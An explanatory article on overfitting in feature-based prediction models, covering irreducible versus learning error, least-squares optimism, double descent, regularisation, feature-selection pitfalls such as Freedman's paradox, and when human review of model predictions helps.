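# Overfitting in feature-based models and the use of human review to catch it

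## Models built from features, and what counts as noise

A feature-based model is a rule that predicts an outcome from a list of measured attributes, called features. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to judge which patients are in danger. Some employers and courts use them too. The rule comes from past cases, which contain coincidences as well as real patterns. A model overfits when its rule includes coincidences that make its predictions on new cases worse.

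When a wrong prediction could deprive someone of a loan or their freedom, people often propose having a person review the model's predictions before decisions are made. One hope is that the reviewer will spot patterns that make no sense. Whether reviewers can do that, and what else they might contribute, depends a good deal on what "noise" means, which a very small example helps define.

### Six loan applicants

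The applicants in this table are invented. Each has five features and an outcome, and the last column holds a model's prediction.

| Applicant | Income (thousands a year) | Debt (% of income) | Years in job | Missed payments | Years at address | Repaid? | Predicted chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 3 | yes | 0.70 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | yes | 0.95 |
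| C | 30 | 50 | 0 | 2 | 6 | no | 0.10 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0.55 |
| E | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 3 | no | 0.70 |
| F | 20 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 9 | no | 0.35 |

Suppose the lender has several thousand older loans in the same format. Fitting a model means searching for the weights, one for each feature, that bring its predictions as close as possible to the outcomes of those loans. Say the resulting rule starts at 0.50, adds 0.05 for every 10,000 of income, subtracts 0.05 for every ten percentage points of debt, adds 0.02 for each year in the job, subtracts 0.15 for each missed payment, and gives years at address a weight of zero. For applicant D that gives 0.50 + 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.55. D repaid, which counts as 1, so the error is 0.45.

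This is a linear regression, about the simplest model of its kind. Logistic regression passes the weighted sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A scorecard uses whole points so that a clerk or a nurse can add them up by hand. A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of splits (more than one missed payment? debt above 40%?), and an ensemble combines the results of many trees. Linear classifiers on extracted features also belong here. They use one program to turn a scan or a text into a list of numbers and a second to weight them. With any of these models, a person can at least print the list of inputs and ask why each one is included, although the answer is hard to work out when there are a few hundred trees.

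### Noise depends on what somebody measured

Applicants A and E have the same values for all five features, but A repaid and E did not. No model built on these features can separate them, because identical inputs give identical outputs. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) call such people "observationally identical". A model minimizes its squared error on such a group by predicting the group's average outcome for everyone in it.

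Suppose that 70% of all applicants with A's values repay. Then 0.70 is the best prediction available, and it still leaves an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A prediction of 0.80 would raise the error to 0.22. The 0.21 comes from the spread of outcomes inside the group, and Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error. The additional 0.01 is learning error, which comes from the distance between the prediction and the true group average. Over all groups together:

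E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X the features, f̂ the fitted rule and E an average over cases and over the training samples that could have produced the rule. The first term on the right is irreducible error and the second is learning error. Signal is the part of the outcome that relates to the features in new cases too, which here means the group averages, and noise is the rest. Overfitting increases learning error because it pulls the fitted rule away from the group averages and towards the noise in particular past cases.

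"Irreducible" is a slightly unfortunate word, though, because adding a feature can reduce this noise. Suppose a quarter of the people in A's group have a serious illness that the application form does not ask about, and that 10% of the ill repay, compared with 90% of the others. The group average is still 70%. If the form asked about illness, the group would split into two, with best predictions of 0.10 and 0.90, and the average squared error would drop from 0.21 to 0.09. More than half of the original noise came from not knowing who was ill. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point with a picture in which two classes overlap along one feature but separate when a second is added. Adding a feature reduces uncertainty only on average, however. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, gives the example of a property whose other features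 make a sale look almost impossible, until a further feature identifies it as a Park Avenue penthouse. This moves the chance of a sale closer to a half, so the outcome for that property becomes more uncertain.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers tried to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 features recorded between birth and age nine. The best model reached an R² of 0.19 on children it had not been fitted to, where 0 means predicting the average for everybody and 1 means predicting perfectly. To find out what sort of thing ends up in the noise, Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the prediction.

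Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. During that term he had moved his online schooling to the basement, where he often played video games. Lola's average was 3.75, against a predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents provided an address in a better school's area. The survey had no questions about these circumstances. Hennessey's predicted average was 2.71 and her actual average was 1.25. On the survey, she answered that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of four possible answers, so it covered both distant relationships and ones with physical fights and calls to the police.

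These cases differ in whether a human reviewer could have known what the model was missing. Nobody looking at Charles at age nine could have known about the basement. A teacher might have known about Lola's neighbour. Someone could in principle have found out about Hennessey's trouble at the time, but she remembered crying in school while the staff had no idea what was wrong. The interviewers were also explaining outcomes that had already happened, which is much easier than predicting them. They did not find a short list of missing features that would have improved the predictions much overall.

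Researchers have measured this difference in medicine. The Glasgow-Blatchford score is used to assess emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, based on nine features that include blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Blood thinners can make severe bleeding more likely, but they are not among the nine features. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) note in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that a patient's use of them may not even appear in the health record, though a doctor can ask about it. For the score, the effect of an unrecorded drug or illness is therefore noise, even though a doctor who learns of it can use that information.

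Alur and colleagues took 3,617 of these patients and paired those with the same values on the nine features. They then calculated the effect of swapping the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. If the decisions reflected no information beyond the nine features, a swap should help about as often as it hurts. In 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse, 2 would have made them better, and the rest would have made no difference. So the doctors were using something outside the score, although the test cannot identify it, and it need not have been blood thinners. The test also does not account for the possibility that admission affected what happened to the patients afterwards.

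The extra knowledge did not make the doctors more accurate overall. They admitted 86% of the patients and were right in 55% of cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%. Human decisions also contain noise. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team had lost unexpectedly.

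### Training data, test data and four measures of error

A model's training data are the cases it is fitted to. Its test data are separate cases used only to measure its error. In the loan example, the older loans are training data and the six applicants are test data. If the lender had fitted the model to the six applicants alone, it would have had six numbers to adjust (five weights and the starting value) and only five distinct sets of features to match, because A and E have the same features. The model could then have reproduced the outcomes of B, C, D and F exactly and given 0.50 for A and E. It could have matched those four outcomes just as exactly if coin tosses had decided who repaid, so a close fit to training data is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well.

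The Fragile Families Challenge organisers divided 4,242 families into three groups with this in mind. Researchers fitted their models to data from 2,121 families. The organisers used another 530 to give contestants instant feedback on their entries, and held back the remaining 1,591 until the final scoring.

Four measures of error are common:

- Accuracy is the share of cases that the model puts in the right class, once somebody has chosen a cut-off.
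- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share classified correctly among cases with the outcome and the share classified correctly among cases without it.
- Mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome (for predicted probabilities it also goes by the name of Brier score).
- The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random case without it, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.

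The mean squared error on the six applicants is 0.153, compared with 0.25 if every prediction were 0.50. Applicant E alone accounts for more than half of the 0.153.

Accuracy is misleadingly high when the outcome is rare. If one borrower in a hundred defaults, a rule that approves everybody is 99% accurate but finds no defaulters, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Performance measures can also give quite different results when the outcome is common. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. With a cut-off at 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 women with benign tumours and correctly did not flag the other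 296. Its accuracy is 0.79, its balanced accuracy works out at 0.80, and its AUC is 0.91.

None of these figures distinguishes a missed cancer from an unnecessary operation. The low cut-off does, because using it means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. Whether to accept that is a medical judgement that can't be derived from a dataset. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, even women at very high risk would fall below the cut-off, but the AUC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change. The actual ADNEX probabilities were too low for these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

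### Many features, few cases

The lender's several thousand loans are plenty for five features. Many real problems have far fewer cases relative to the number of features. Following people for years is expensive, and *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, a working paper by Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), puts the usual limit for such surveys at a few thousand people. The Challenge had about six features for every training case.

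In medicine the rarity of the outcome makes the shortage worse. A hospital with 5,000 patients and 50 deaths has only 50 deaths to learn from. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist from 2014, says that overfitting typically arises when people with the outcome are few relative to the variables under consideration, and gives ten such people per variable as a frequent recommendation. Psychiatry mostly falls short of that. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a review of 308 models, could estimate the ratio for 238 of them. The median was 3.98, and 64 models reached ten. (Ten is a rule of thumb, so a model with eight is not thereby broken.)

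Comparable counts for credit, hiring and justice are harder to find, but known outcomes are limited in all three. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, an employer learns who performs well only among the people it hired, and a court learns who returns for trial only among those it released. Features are easy to collect, because application forms and case files already hold dozens. A large bank may have millions of ordinary loans but few for a new product or an unusual type of borrower.

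Adding the missing features can also cause problems. Lundberg and colleagues explain that more features reduce irreducible error but may increase learning error, while more cases reduce learning error and leave irreducible error unchanged. An expert who cut the 12,942 features to 1,000, and allowed a weight for each feature and each pair of features, would still have 500,500 weights to estimate. The illness column that helped the lender so much would be one of many candidate columns, most of them useless, and it is hard to tell from a small dataset which ones are useful.

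### Reviewing the model and reviewing the case

A person can enter this process at two points. One is model review, in which someone examines the model's features, weights and tests before or during its use. A reviewer of the loan model might ask why it needs years at address, or how many defaults the weight on missed payments is based on. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal tool for assessing the quality, risk of bias and applicability of prediction models. Raters in the psychiatry review used PROBAST and judged the development of 291 of the 308 models to be at high risk of bias, most commonly because there were too few outcome events. They did this without collecting data from new patients. A high risk of bias is only a warning, and some of those models may still predict well.

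In case review, someone examines a single prediction before anyone acts on it. For example, a loan officer sees that applicant E has a predicted 0.70 chance of repaying, talks to him, hears about the illness and refuses the loan. This departure from the model's output is called an override. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, say that experts can help by distinguishing cases that "look the same" to an algorithm. The expert may have information that the features lack, such as a broken leg that changes an otherwise safe prediction about someone's evening. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) adds that the expert may instead be applying a rule that the chosen type of model cannot express.

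The model's 0.70 was the right average for people with E's features. The loan officer improved on it with a fact from outside the data, which corrected irreducible error rather than overfitting. Overfitting is an error in the model's weights that affects many predictions, and it can't be detected from a single one, because a 0.70 that should have been 0.60 looks like any other 0.70. With enough cases, test data can expose such a gap, but they cannot reveal that E is ill or that a feature will stop working next year. The case for human review therefore depends on which problems a person and a test on data can each catch that the other cannot.

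## What overfitting is: training error against error on new data

Suppose the lender adds features to its model, refits it, and finds smaller errors on the old loans. With least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, adding features can never make those errors larger. The method picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, and it could always give a new feature a weight of zero. So the improvement tells the lender almost nothing. What the lender needs to know is the expected error on new cases from the same source:

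Err = E[(y₀ − f̂(x₀))²]

Here x₀ and y₀ are the features and outcome of a new case, and f̂ and E are as before. A model overfits if a less closely fitted alternative, such as one with fewer features or smaller weights, has a higher training error but a lower Err. It underfits if a closer fit would lower Err. Giving every applicant the same 0.60 chance of repaying would underfit, because missed payments help predict who repays.

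Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares fitting a model, which means choosing among a great many possible rules, to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. For least squares, one can calculate exactly how much of a fitted model's apparent success is luck.

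### The optimism of least squares

Suppose we have n cases and p features, chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes. Each outcome is the true average for cases with the same feature values, plus noise with variance σ². Assume for now that some weighted sum of the features gives the true averages.

The n noise values together form one arrow in a space with n dimensions. The weighted sums of p features can reach only a flat part of that space with p dimensions, and least squares moves the outcomes to the nearest point in it. The signal already lies in the flat part. The noise has the same variance in every direction, so on average a share p/n of its squared length lies in the flat part too, and the model reproduces that share as if it were signal. Only the rest remains as training error:

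training error = σ²(1 − p/n)

Now imagine that the same borrowers could take out the same loans again with fresh luck. The predictions would miss all of the new noise, which costs σ². They would also still contain the old noise that the model had absorbed, which costs another σ²p/n:

error on new outcomes at the same inputs = σ²(1 + p/n)

Training error understates the error on new outcomes by 2pσ²/n, an amount statisticians call optimism. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) also gives a version for any fitting method, which is twice the average covariance between each training outcome and the model's prediction for that case. The more a prediction follows the noise in its own case, the larger the optimism. For least squares, the optimism is still 2pσ²/n even when no weighted sum gives the true averages, because this mismatch adds the same amount to both errors.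 Adding 2pσ²/n to the training error therefore gives a fair estimate of the error at the same inputs. This correction is known as Mallows' Cp.

But new applicants have different inputs from old ones. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the expected error of least squares is never smaller at new inputs than at the old ones. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the exact expected error at new inputs when the features are independent and normally distributed. If the model leaves out no relevant feature and p is at most n − 2, that error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

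Suppose a model is fitted to 100 cases with 50 features, all unrelated to the outcome. The outcomes have mean zero and variance 1. The expected training error is 1 − 50/100 = 0.50, so the features seem to explain half of the variation. The expected error is 1.50 on new outcomes at the same inputs and 1 + 50/49, or about 2.02, on new cases. Always predicting the mean, zero, would give an expected error of 1.00 on both the training cases and new cases, about half the fitted model's error on new cases.

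The total optimism here is 1.52, but the Cp correction adds only 1.00, so even the corrected figure would be much too low for new applicants. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the problem either, because they are typically about 0.14 above or below zero and a reviewer would have no particular reason to single one out. All of this assumes that the 50 features were fixed in advance. Choosing the 50 best-looking features from a longer list makes the optimism larger, as the next section explains.

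### Why a gap does not prove overfitting

Any model fitted by least squares has some optimism, including a very good one. Suppose that the lender has 100 cases and ten features that all matter, each adding 0.1 to the variance of the outcome, and that the noise variance is still 1. The same formulas give the expected errors if it uses all ten, only five, or none. (An omitted feature counts as extra noise.)

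| Features used | Training error | Error on new cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 1.58 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The gap between training and test error shrinks as the model gets worse. Cutting features until the two errors agreed would leave no model at all. Showing that the ten-feature model overfits would require finding a model with a lower error on new cases, and neither of the smaller models meets that requirement.

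### Bias and variance

The extra error of a fitted model comes from bias and variance. Suppose the same borrowers took out the same loans in four histories but had different luck in each. A flexible model fitted to each history gives an applicant like A predictions of 0.62, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.78. Their average is 0.70, the true repayment rate in A's group, so the model has no bias for this applicant. Its variance, the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, is 0.0040. A more rigid model gives 0.64, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.66. Its average prediction is 0.05 too low, a squared bias of 0.0025, but its variance is only 0.00005. Its total extra error is therefore 0.00255, which is lower than the flexible model's 0.0040.

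For a new case, with X standing for the features of all the training cases and f(x₀) for the true average outcome at x₀, the full decomposition is:

Err = σ² + E[(E[f̂(x₀) | X, x₀] − f(x₀))²] + E[Var(f̂(x₀) | X, x₀)]

The first term is the irreducible error, the second is squared bias, and the third is variance. Lundberg and colleagues call the sum of the last two learning error. Overfitting usually means that a model has too much variance, and underfitting usually means that it has too much bias.

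Greater flexibility tends to lower bias and raise variance, which produces the U-shaped error curve often described in textbooks, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Curth (2024) illustrates the point in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the average outcome of the k training cases most similar to the new one. The model is most flexible at k = 1. For a case in the training data, the nearest neighbour is then the case itself, so the bias is zero. For a new case, the nearest neighbour may be far away, so the prediction can be biased. In Curth's simulation with 100 training cases and five features, raising k from 1 towards 10 made the model less flexible but reduced both bias and variance on new cases.

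### More features than cases

With 100 or more features and 100 cases, a linear model can generally reproduce every training outcome exactly, noise included. It might seem that nothing could overfit more than that. The definition gives a less simple answer, as the formulas of Belkin and colleagues show when the features are again pure noise and σ² = 1:

| Features | Training error | New outcomes, same inputs | New cases |
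|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 |
| 99 to 101 | 0.01 or 0 | 1.99 or 2.00 | infinite |
| 110 | 0 | 2.00 | 12.11 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

With more than 100 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. The table assumes the minimum-norm fit, the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. One reason to use this fit is that gradient descent, a common method that adjusts the weights in small steps, also reaches it if the weights start at zero.

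Near 100 features, the model has barely enough freedom to match the outcomes, and it can do so only with large weights that cancel out on the training cases but not on new ones. With 1,000 features, the model can spread the same noise over many small weights. In this example, the excess error on new cases equals the sum of the squared weights, n/(p − n − 1), which is about 11 with 110 features and 0.11 with 1,000. Training error is zero for both models, so it can't be used to compare them. Both overfit by the definition, since predicting the mean would do better, but the larger one does so only slightly. It is also far better than the smaller model with 50 features.

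The rise and second fall in the last column are called double descent, a name from a 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal. Full double descent also starts with a fall, as the first features bring in signal. People mostly associate the pattern with neural networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to some three decades before the 2019 paper, which also reported it for random forests. Curth suggests that statisticians paid it little attention partly because they often studied error on new outcomes at the training inputs, where a second descent is impossible. Any model that fits the training data exactly will predict the old outcome at each input. The old and new outcomes each contain noise with variance σ², so the error is always 2σ².

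A second descent in error is not always useful. With pure noise, it only brings the model back towards the error of predicting the mean. Belkin and colleagues also work through an example with real signal, using 40 cases, 100 features, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If the features enter in random order, the error is lowest with all 100, at about 0.67, compared with 1.04 for no features. In their version where a few features carry most of the signal and enter in order of importance, the formula gives an error of about 0.12 with the best 14. This requires knowing the order beforehand, and nobody knows all of it in practice. An expert who knows part of it from outside the data could still help a good deal, at least when the signal is this concentrated.

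Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyze when having more features than cases improves predictions, letting both numbers grow in a fixed ratio. If the features are independent and the model omits nothing relevant, a minimum-norm fit with more features than cases beats a prediction that ignores the features only if the signal variance exceeds the noise variance. When the signal variance is five times the noise variance, the fit needs more than 1.25 features per case to do so, and the error is still lowest with fewer features than cases.

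The lowest error can move beyond the peak if smaller models leave out enough signal, or if the features are noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities. A bank might have thousands of account statistics that all reflect how much money a customer has to spare, and each additional one slightly improves the estimate of that amount. Hastie and colleagues find that in such a model, the error can keep falling as features are added without limit.

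Benign overfitting is an exact fit to noisy data that still predicts almost as well as the best possible rule. Belkin and colleagues credit Bartlett and co-authors with describing the error of such fits through "effective dimensions", which depend on how the data's variation divides among directions. Roughly, for overfitting to be benign, the signal must lie in a few directions where the data vary a lot, and the directions where they vary only slightly must far outnumber the training cases. The model can then use those low-variation directions to fit the noise in each training case, with little effect on its predictions for new cases.

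A large number of features is not enough to make overfitting benign. In the table, all features vary equally, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 of them would reduce the excess error from 0.11 to 0.01. But if a signal were spread evenly over those features, the fit would dilute it too. With 1,000 features and 100 cases, an average of 90% of the squared signal would be lost. It would be a stretch to call this benign, and a long list of features on a loan application does not guarantee that the necessary conditions hold.

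### Double descent in tree models

Banks and hospitals often keep their data in tables and fit trees to them, so it matters whether trees behave in the same way. A single tree can show the ordinary U shape. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (Comesaña Cimadevila, 2025) used trees to predict whether tuberculosis bacteria would resist a drug. The test error was 0.137 for a tree with two leaves (end points), 0.107 with 20 and 0.194 with 500. However, each row of the data was one gene variant, with about 1,500 rows for each bacterial sample, and the paper describes a 70:30 split without explaining whether rows from the same sample were kept together. If they were not, the test data included rows from samples also used in training, so it was not really new.

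Comesaña Cimadevila found double descent only by first enlarging the trees and then averaging more and more of them. This fits what Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in 2023, that the second descent in the 2019 paper's tree examples came from switching between two ways of making a model larger. Averaging itself lowers error, so the error curve turns downwards when the method switches from growing trees to averaging them.

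More recent work shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Kanoh (2026), in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, studied boosting, which adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors. Boosting software considers a limited number of places to split each feature, and Kanoh varied only that number. Models trained on 1,000 cases showed a peak and a second descent on all 18 datasets. With the default settings of one popular program, the median rise was 0.40 and the median fall 0.46, on a scale where the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. Scrambling some of the training outcomes made the peak more pronounced, as expected if the model was fitting noise.

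These models had up to a million trees, however, far more than people normally use. There was no clear peak early in training, and a random forest, which averages separately grown trees, showed none at all. Kanoh's result comes from a preprint and concerns numerical outcomes such as house prices. It suggests that double descent in boosted trees is real, but it gives a lender little reason to take a model past the peak in the hope of getting a better one. Stopping early or averaging would avoid the peak.

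### Penalties, early stopping and averaging

Regularisation deliberately limits how closely a model fits its training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The lasso instead penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero.

Both methods reduce variance by pulling weights towards zero, and both introduce bias because they pull on the real weights too. Take 100 cases with σ² = 1, normally distributed noise, and uncorrelated features that each have a variance of 1. Ridge with λ = 1 then halves every least-squares weight. A lasso penalty can be set so that it moves each weight 0.1 closer to zero and stops there. The average squared error in a single weight depends on its true value:

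| True weight | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0072 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0650 | 0.0200 |

For a large true weight, both penalties increase the error, and ridge's error is over six times that of least squares. But if 49 of 50 features are useless and one has a true weight of 0.5, the total error is 0.50 for least squares, 0.19 for ridge and 0.09 for the lasso. Ridge does better when many features each matter a little.

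The lasso's optimism is also small for a method that uses the outcomes to choose features. For normal noise, Rosset and Tibshirani give it as 2σ²/n times the average number of features kept. Shrinking the remaining weights offsets the extra overfitting caused by searching for features. Refitting the chosen features without a penalty removes this offset.

A well-chosen ridge penalty also removes the double descent peak in the linear models that Hastie and colleagues study. When the signal has no special relation to the directions in which the features vary most, the best ridge fit beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of features to cases. But in their example with a few underlying quantities, the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are very many features.

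Early stopping works in a similar way. Gradient descent that starts from zero takes a while to build up large weights, so ending it early keeps them smaller, much as a ridge penalty would. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026) describes a customer support neural network with 147.8 million adjustable numbers. Its training error fell steadily, but its score for ranking new cases peaked at 0.752 on the fifth pass through the data and then declined. Stopping at the fifth pass would have kept the best version. But when training stops early, any real pattern the model learns slowly will be missing or too weak.

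Averaging models reduces variance without shrinking anything. If m models each have variance v and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance ρv + (1 − ρ)v/m. With 50 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.31v. In Comesaña Cimadevila's data, averaging 50 trees with 100 leaves each reduced the test error from 0.136 to 0.097, though the same doubt about the split applies. If the models are all of one kind, the average has the same bias as each of them. Averaging works well only if the models differ, so random forests give each tree a random sample of the cases and each split a random choice of features. This can make the individual trees more biased than a single tree grown on all the cases and features.

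The modeller still has to choose how strong a penalty should be or when to stop training. Training error can't guide this choice, because it is always lowest with the weakest penalty and the longest training. The usual method is cross-validation, which scores each setting on cases left out of the fitting. For ridge regression, Hastie and colleagues prove that leaving out one case at a time selects a penalty that performs as well as the best one when the dataset is large.

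## How searching through many features produces false findings

The formulas for the optimism of least squares assume that the modeller chose the features before looking at the outcomes. But modellers often start with hundreds or thousands of candidate features, check which ones are associated with the outcome in the training data, and build the model from those. This search, called feature selection, itself fits noise before anyone has estimated the final model's weights.

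### The best of 5,000 useless features

Suppose we have 50 cases and 5,000 features, all of them pure noise. In a sample this small, the correlation between a useless feature and the outcome is rarely zero. It varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14. The usual 5% significance test passes any correlation more than 0.28 away from zero. A useless feature gets that far 5% of the time, so about 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 of them will pass. This is the multiple comparisons problem. (Google Flu Trends, which chose search terms by how well they had tracked past flu, had a far longer list of candidates.)

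We can estimate how strong the best of 5,000 useless features will look by finding the correlation that a single useless feature has a one in 5,000 chance of exceeding in either direction. With 50 cases and normally distributed data, that correlation is about 0.50, so the strongest feature on the list will seem to explain about a quarter of the variation in the outcome.

A single noise feature chosen in advance would do little harm. If the outcome has a variance of 1, a model using it has an expected error of 0.98 on the training data and 1.02 on new cases, compared with 1.00 for predicting the mean. Choosing the best of the 5,000 features lowers the training error to about 0.75 and raises the error on new cases to about 1.25. The earlier formula, 2pσ²/n, would give this gap of 0.50 only for a model with twelve or thirteen features fixed in advance. The finished model has only one feature,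 so a reviewer who didn't know about the other 4,999 might think it too simple to overfit.

A search like this can also miss the real features. If the list included one feature with a true correlation of 0.4, about 20 of the useless ones would have a correlation stronger than 0.4 in a sample of 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so a feature has to pass at the 0.001% level, which takes a correlation of about 0.58. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but the real feature would also fail about 19 times in 20. With 500 cases, the required correlation drops to about 0.20, and the real feature would nearly always pass.

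A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected. *Virtual Dummies* (Koka, Machkour and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. The modeller adds columns of random numbers to the real features, lets a program pick features one at a time, stops it early, and repeats the process with new random columns. There is little reason to keep a feature that is rarely picked before the random columns. The paper also cites a 2017 result that the lasso picks useless features early, mixed in with the useful ones.

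### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed, in *A note on screening regression equations*, that selection can make a worthless model look well supported. He generated 100 cases with 50 noise features and fitted a regression with all 50. He then kept only the features that were significant at the 25% level and fitted a second regression to the same data. Freedman did this ten times. Alexej, in *Freedman’s paradox*, a blog post, repeated it 1,000 times, with these averages:

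| | All 50 features | Selected features, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the training data | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first model gives a fair warning. Its R² of 0.50 looks impressive, but the overall F-test, which checks whether the features jointly predict anything, finds no evidence that they do. After selection, the R² is lower but the typical p-value is well below the usual 0.05. The reason lies in the formula for the F-statistic with n cases and k features:

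F = (R²/k) / ((1 − R²)/(n − k))

With all 50 features, F is (0.50/50)/(0.50/50) = 1, as expected from noise. About a quarter of useless features pass a test at the 25% level, so the second model has 12.5 features on average, and the formula gives (0.31/12.5)/(0.69/87.5), or about 3.1. If Freedman had picked twelve or thirteen features in advance, R² would have been about 0.125 and F would again have been about 1. But he used the first regression to select the features that matched the noise best. Dropping three-quarters of the features therefore removed less than half of the apparent fit, and the formula doesn't account for the ones he tried and discarded.

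The second model also underestimates the noise variance, putting it at 100 × 0.69/87.5, or about 0.79, when the true value is 1. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression* (a different Freedman), warn that because of this underestimate, the real chance of accepting a useless feature can differ greatly from the stated one. They say this becomes a practical concern when there is more than one candidate feature for every four cases (the 1983 example has two), and that the problem is worse in logistic regression than in linear regression.

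The expected error on new outcomes at the same inputs is 1.50 with all 50 features, about 1.31 with the selected features, and about 1.13 with twelve or thirteen features picked in advance. Selection improved the model, although predicting the mean would still have been better. The increase from 1.13 to 1.31 comes from choosing the features by looking at the outcomes.

Selection also distorts the individual weights. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, generated 40 cases with 20 noise features and used stepwise selection, which adds and removes features one at a time according to their p-values. They used a 15% threshold, the default in a popular statistics program. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the intervals for the selected weights contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. With a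 5% threshold, the intervals would never have contained zero, because a feature would stay in the model only if its interval excluded it.

Stepwise selection also misjudges real features if their effects are weak. In a second simulation, one feature had a true weight of 0.05. Stepwise selection usually left it out and kept it only when chance had exaggerated its effect, so its estimated weight averaged 0.168 when it was kept. Lukacs and colleagues recommend averaging over many models instead, counting a weight as zero in the models that omit it. In their simulations, averaging over every possible model gave the weak feature an average weight of 0.031, and in the first simulation the intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time. For real research, they advise against using every possible model (20 features already allow more than a million) and recommend averaging over a smaller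 set of reasonable ones, chosen in advance from theory or past research.

### Selecting features before cross-validation

Cross-validation ought to expose such false findings, but whether it does depends on the order of the steps. Take the 50 cases and 5,000 noise features again, and suppose that the outcome is "yes" for half of the cases. A modeller might do the following:

1. Use all 50 cases to find the 100 features most strongly correlated with the outcome.
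2. Divide the cases into ten groups of five.
3. Fit a classifier with those 100 features to nine of the groups, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once.

The classifier never trains on the cases that test it in the third step, but the first step already used their outcomes to select features. Each of the 100 features was selected partly because its values in the test group happened to match the outcomes there. The classifier then seems to predict those outcomes, when it is only recovering information introduced by the selection step. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman use this example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* and give an average estimated error of about 3%. The true error is 50%, because noise can't predict an outcome.

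The correct procedure repeats the first step in every round, using only the nine training groups. A useless feature that happened to match the outcomes in 45 cases has no reason to match them in the other five, so the estimate returns to about 50%. (If the modeller also uses the data to decide how many features to keep, that choice needs its own inner round of testing, known as nested cross-validation.)

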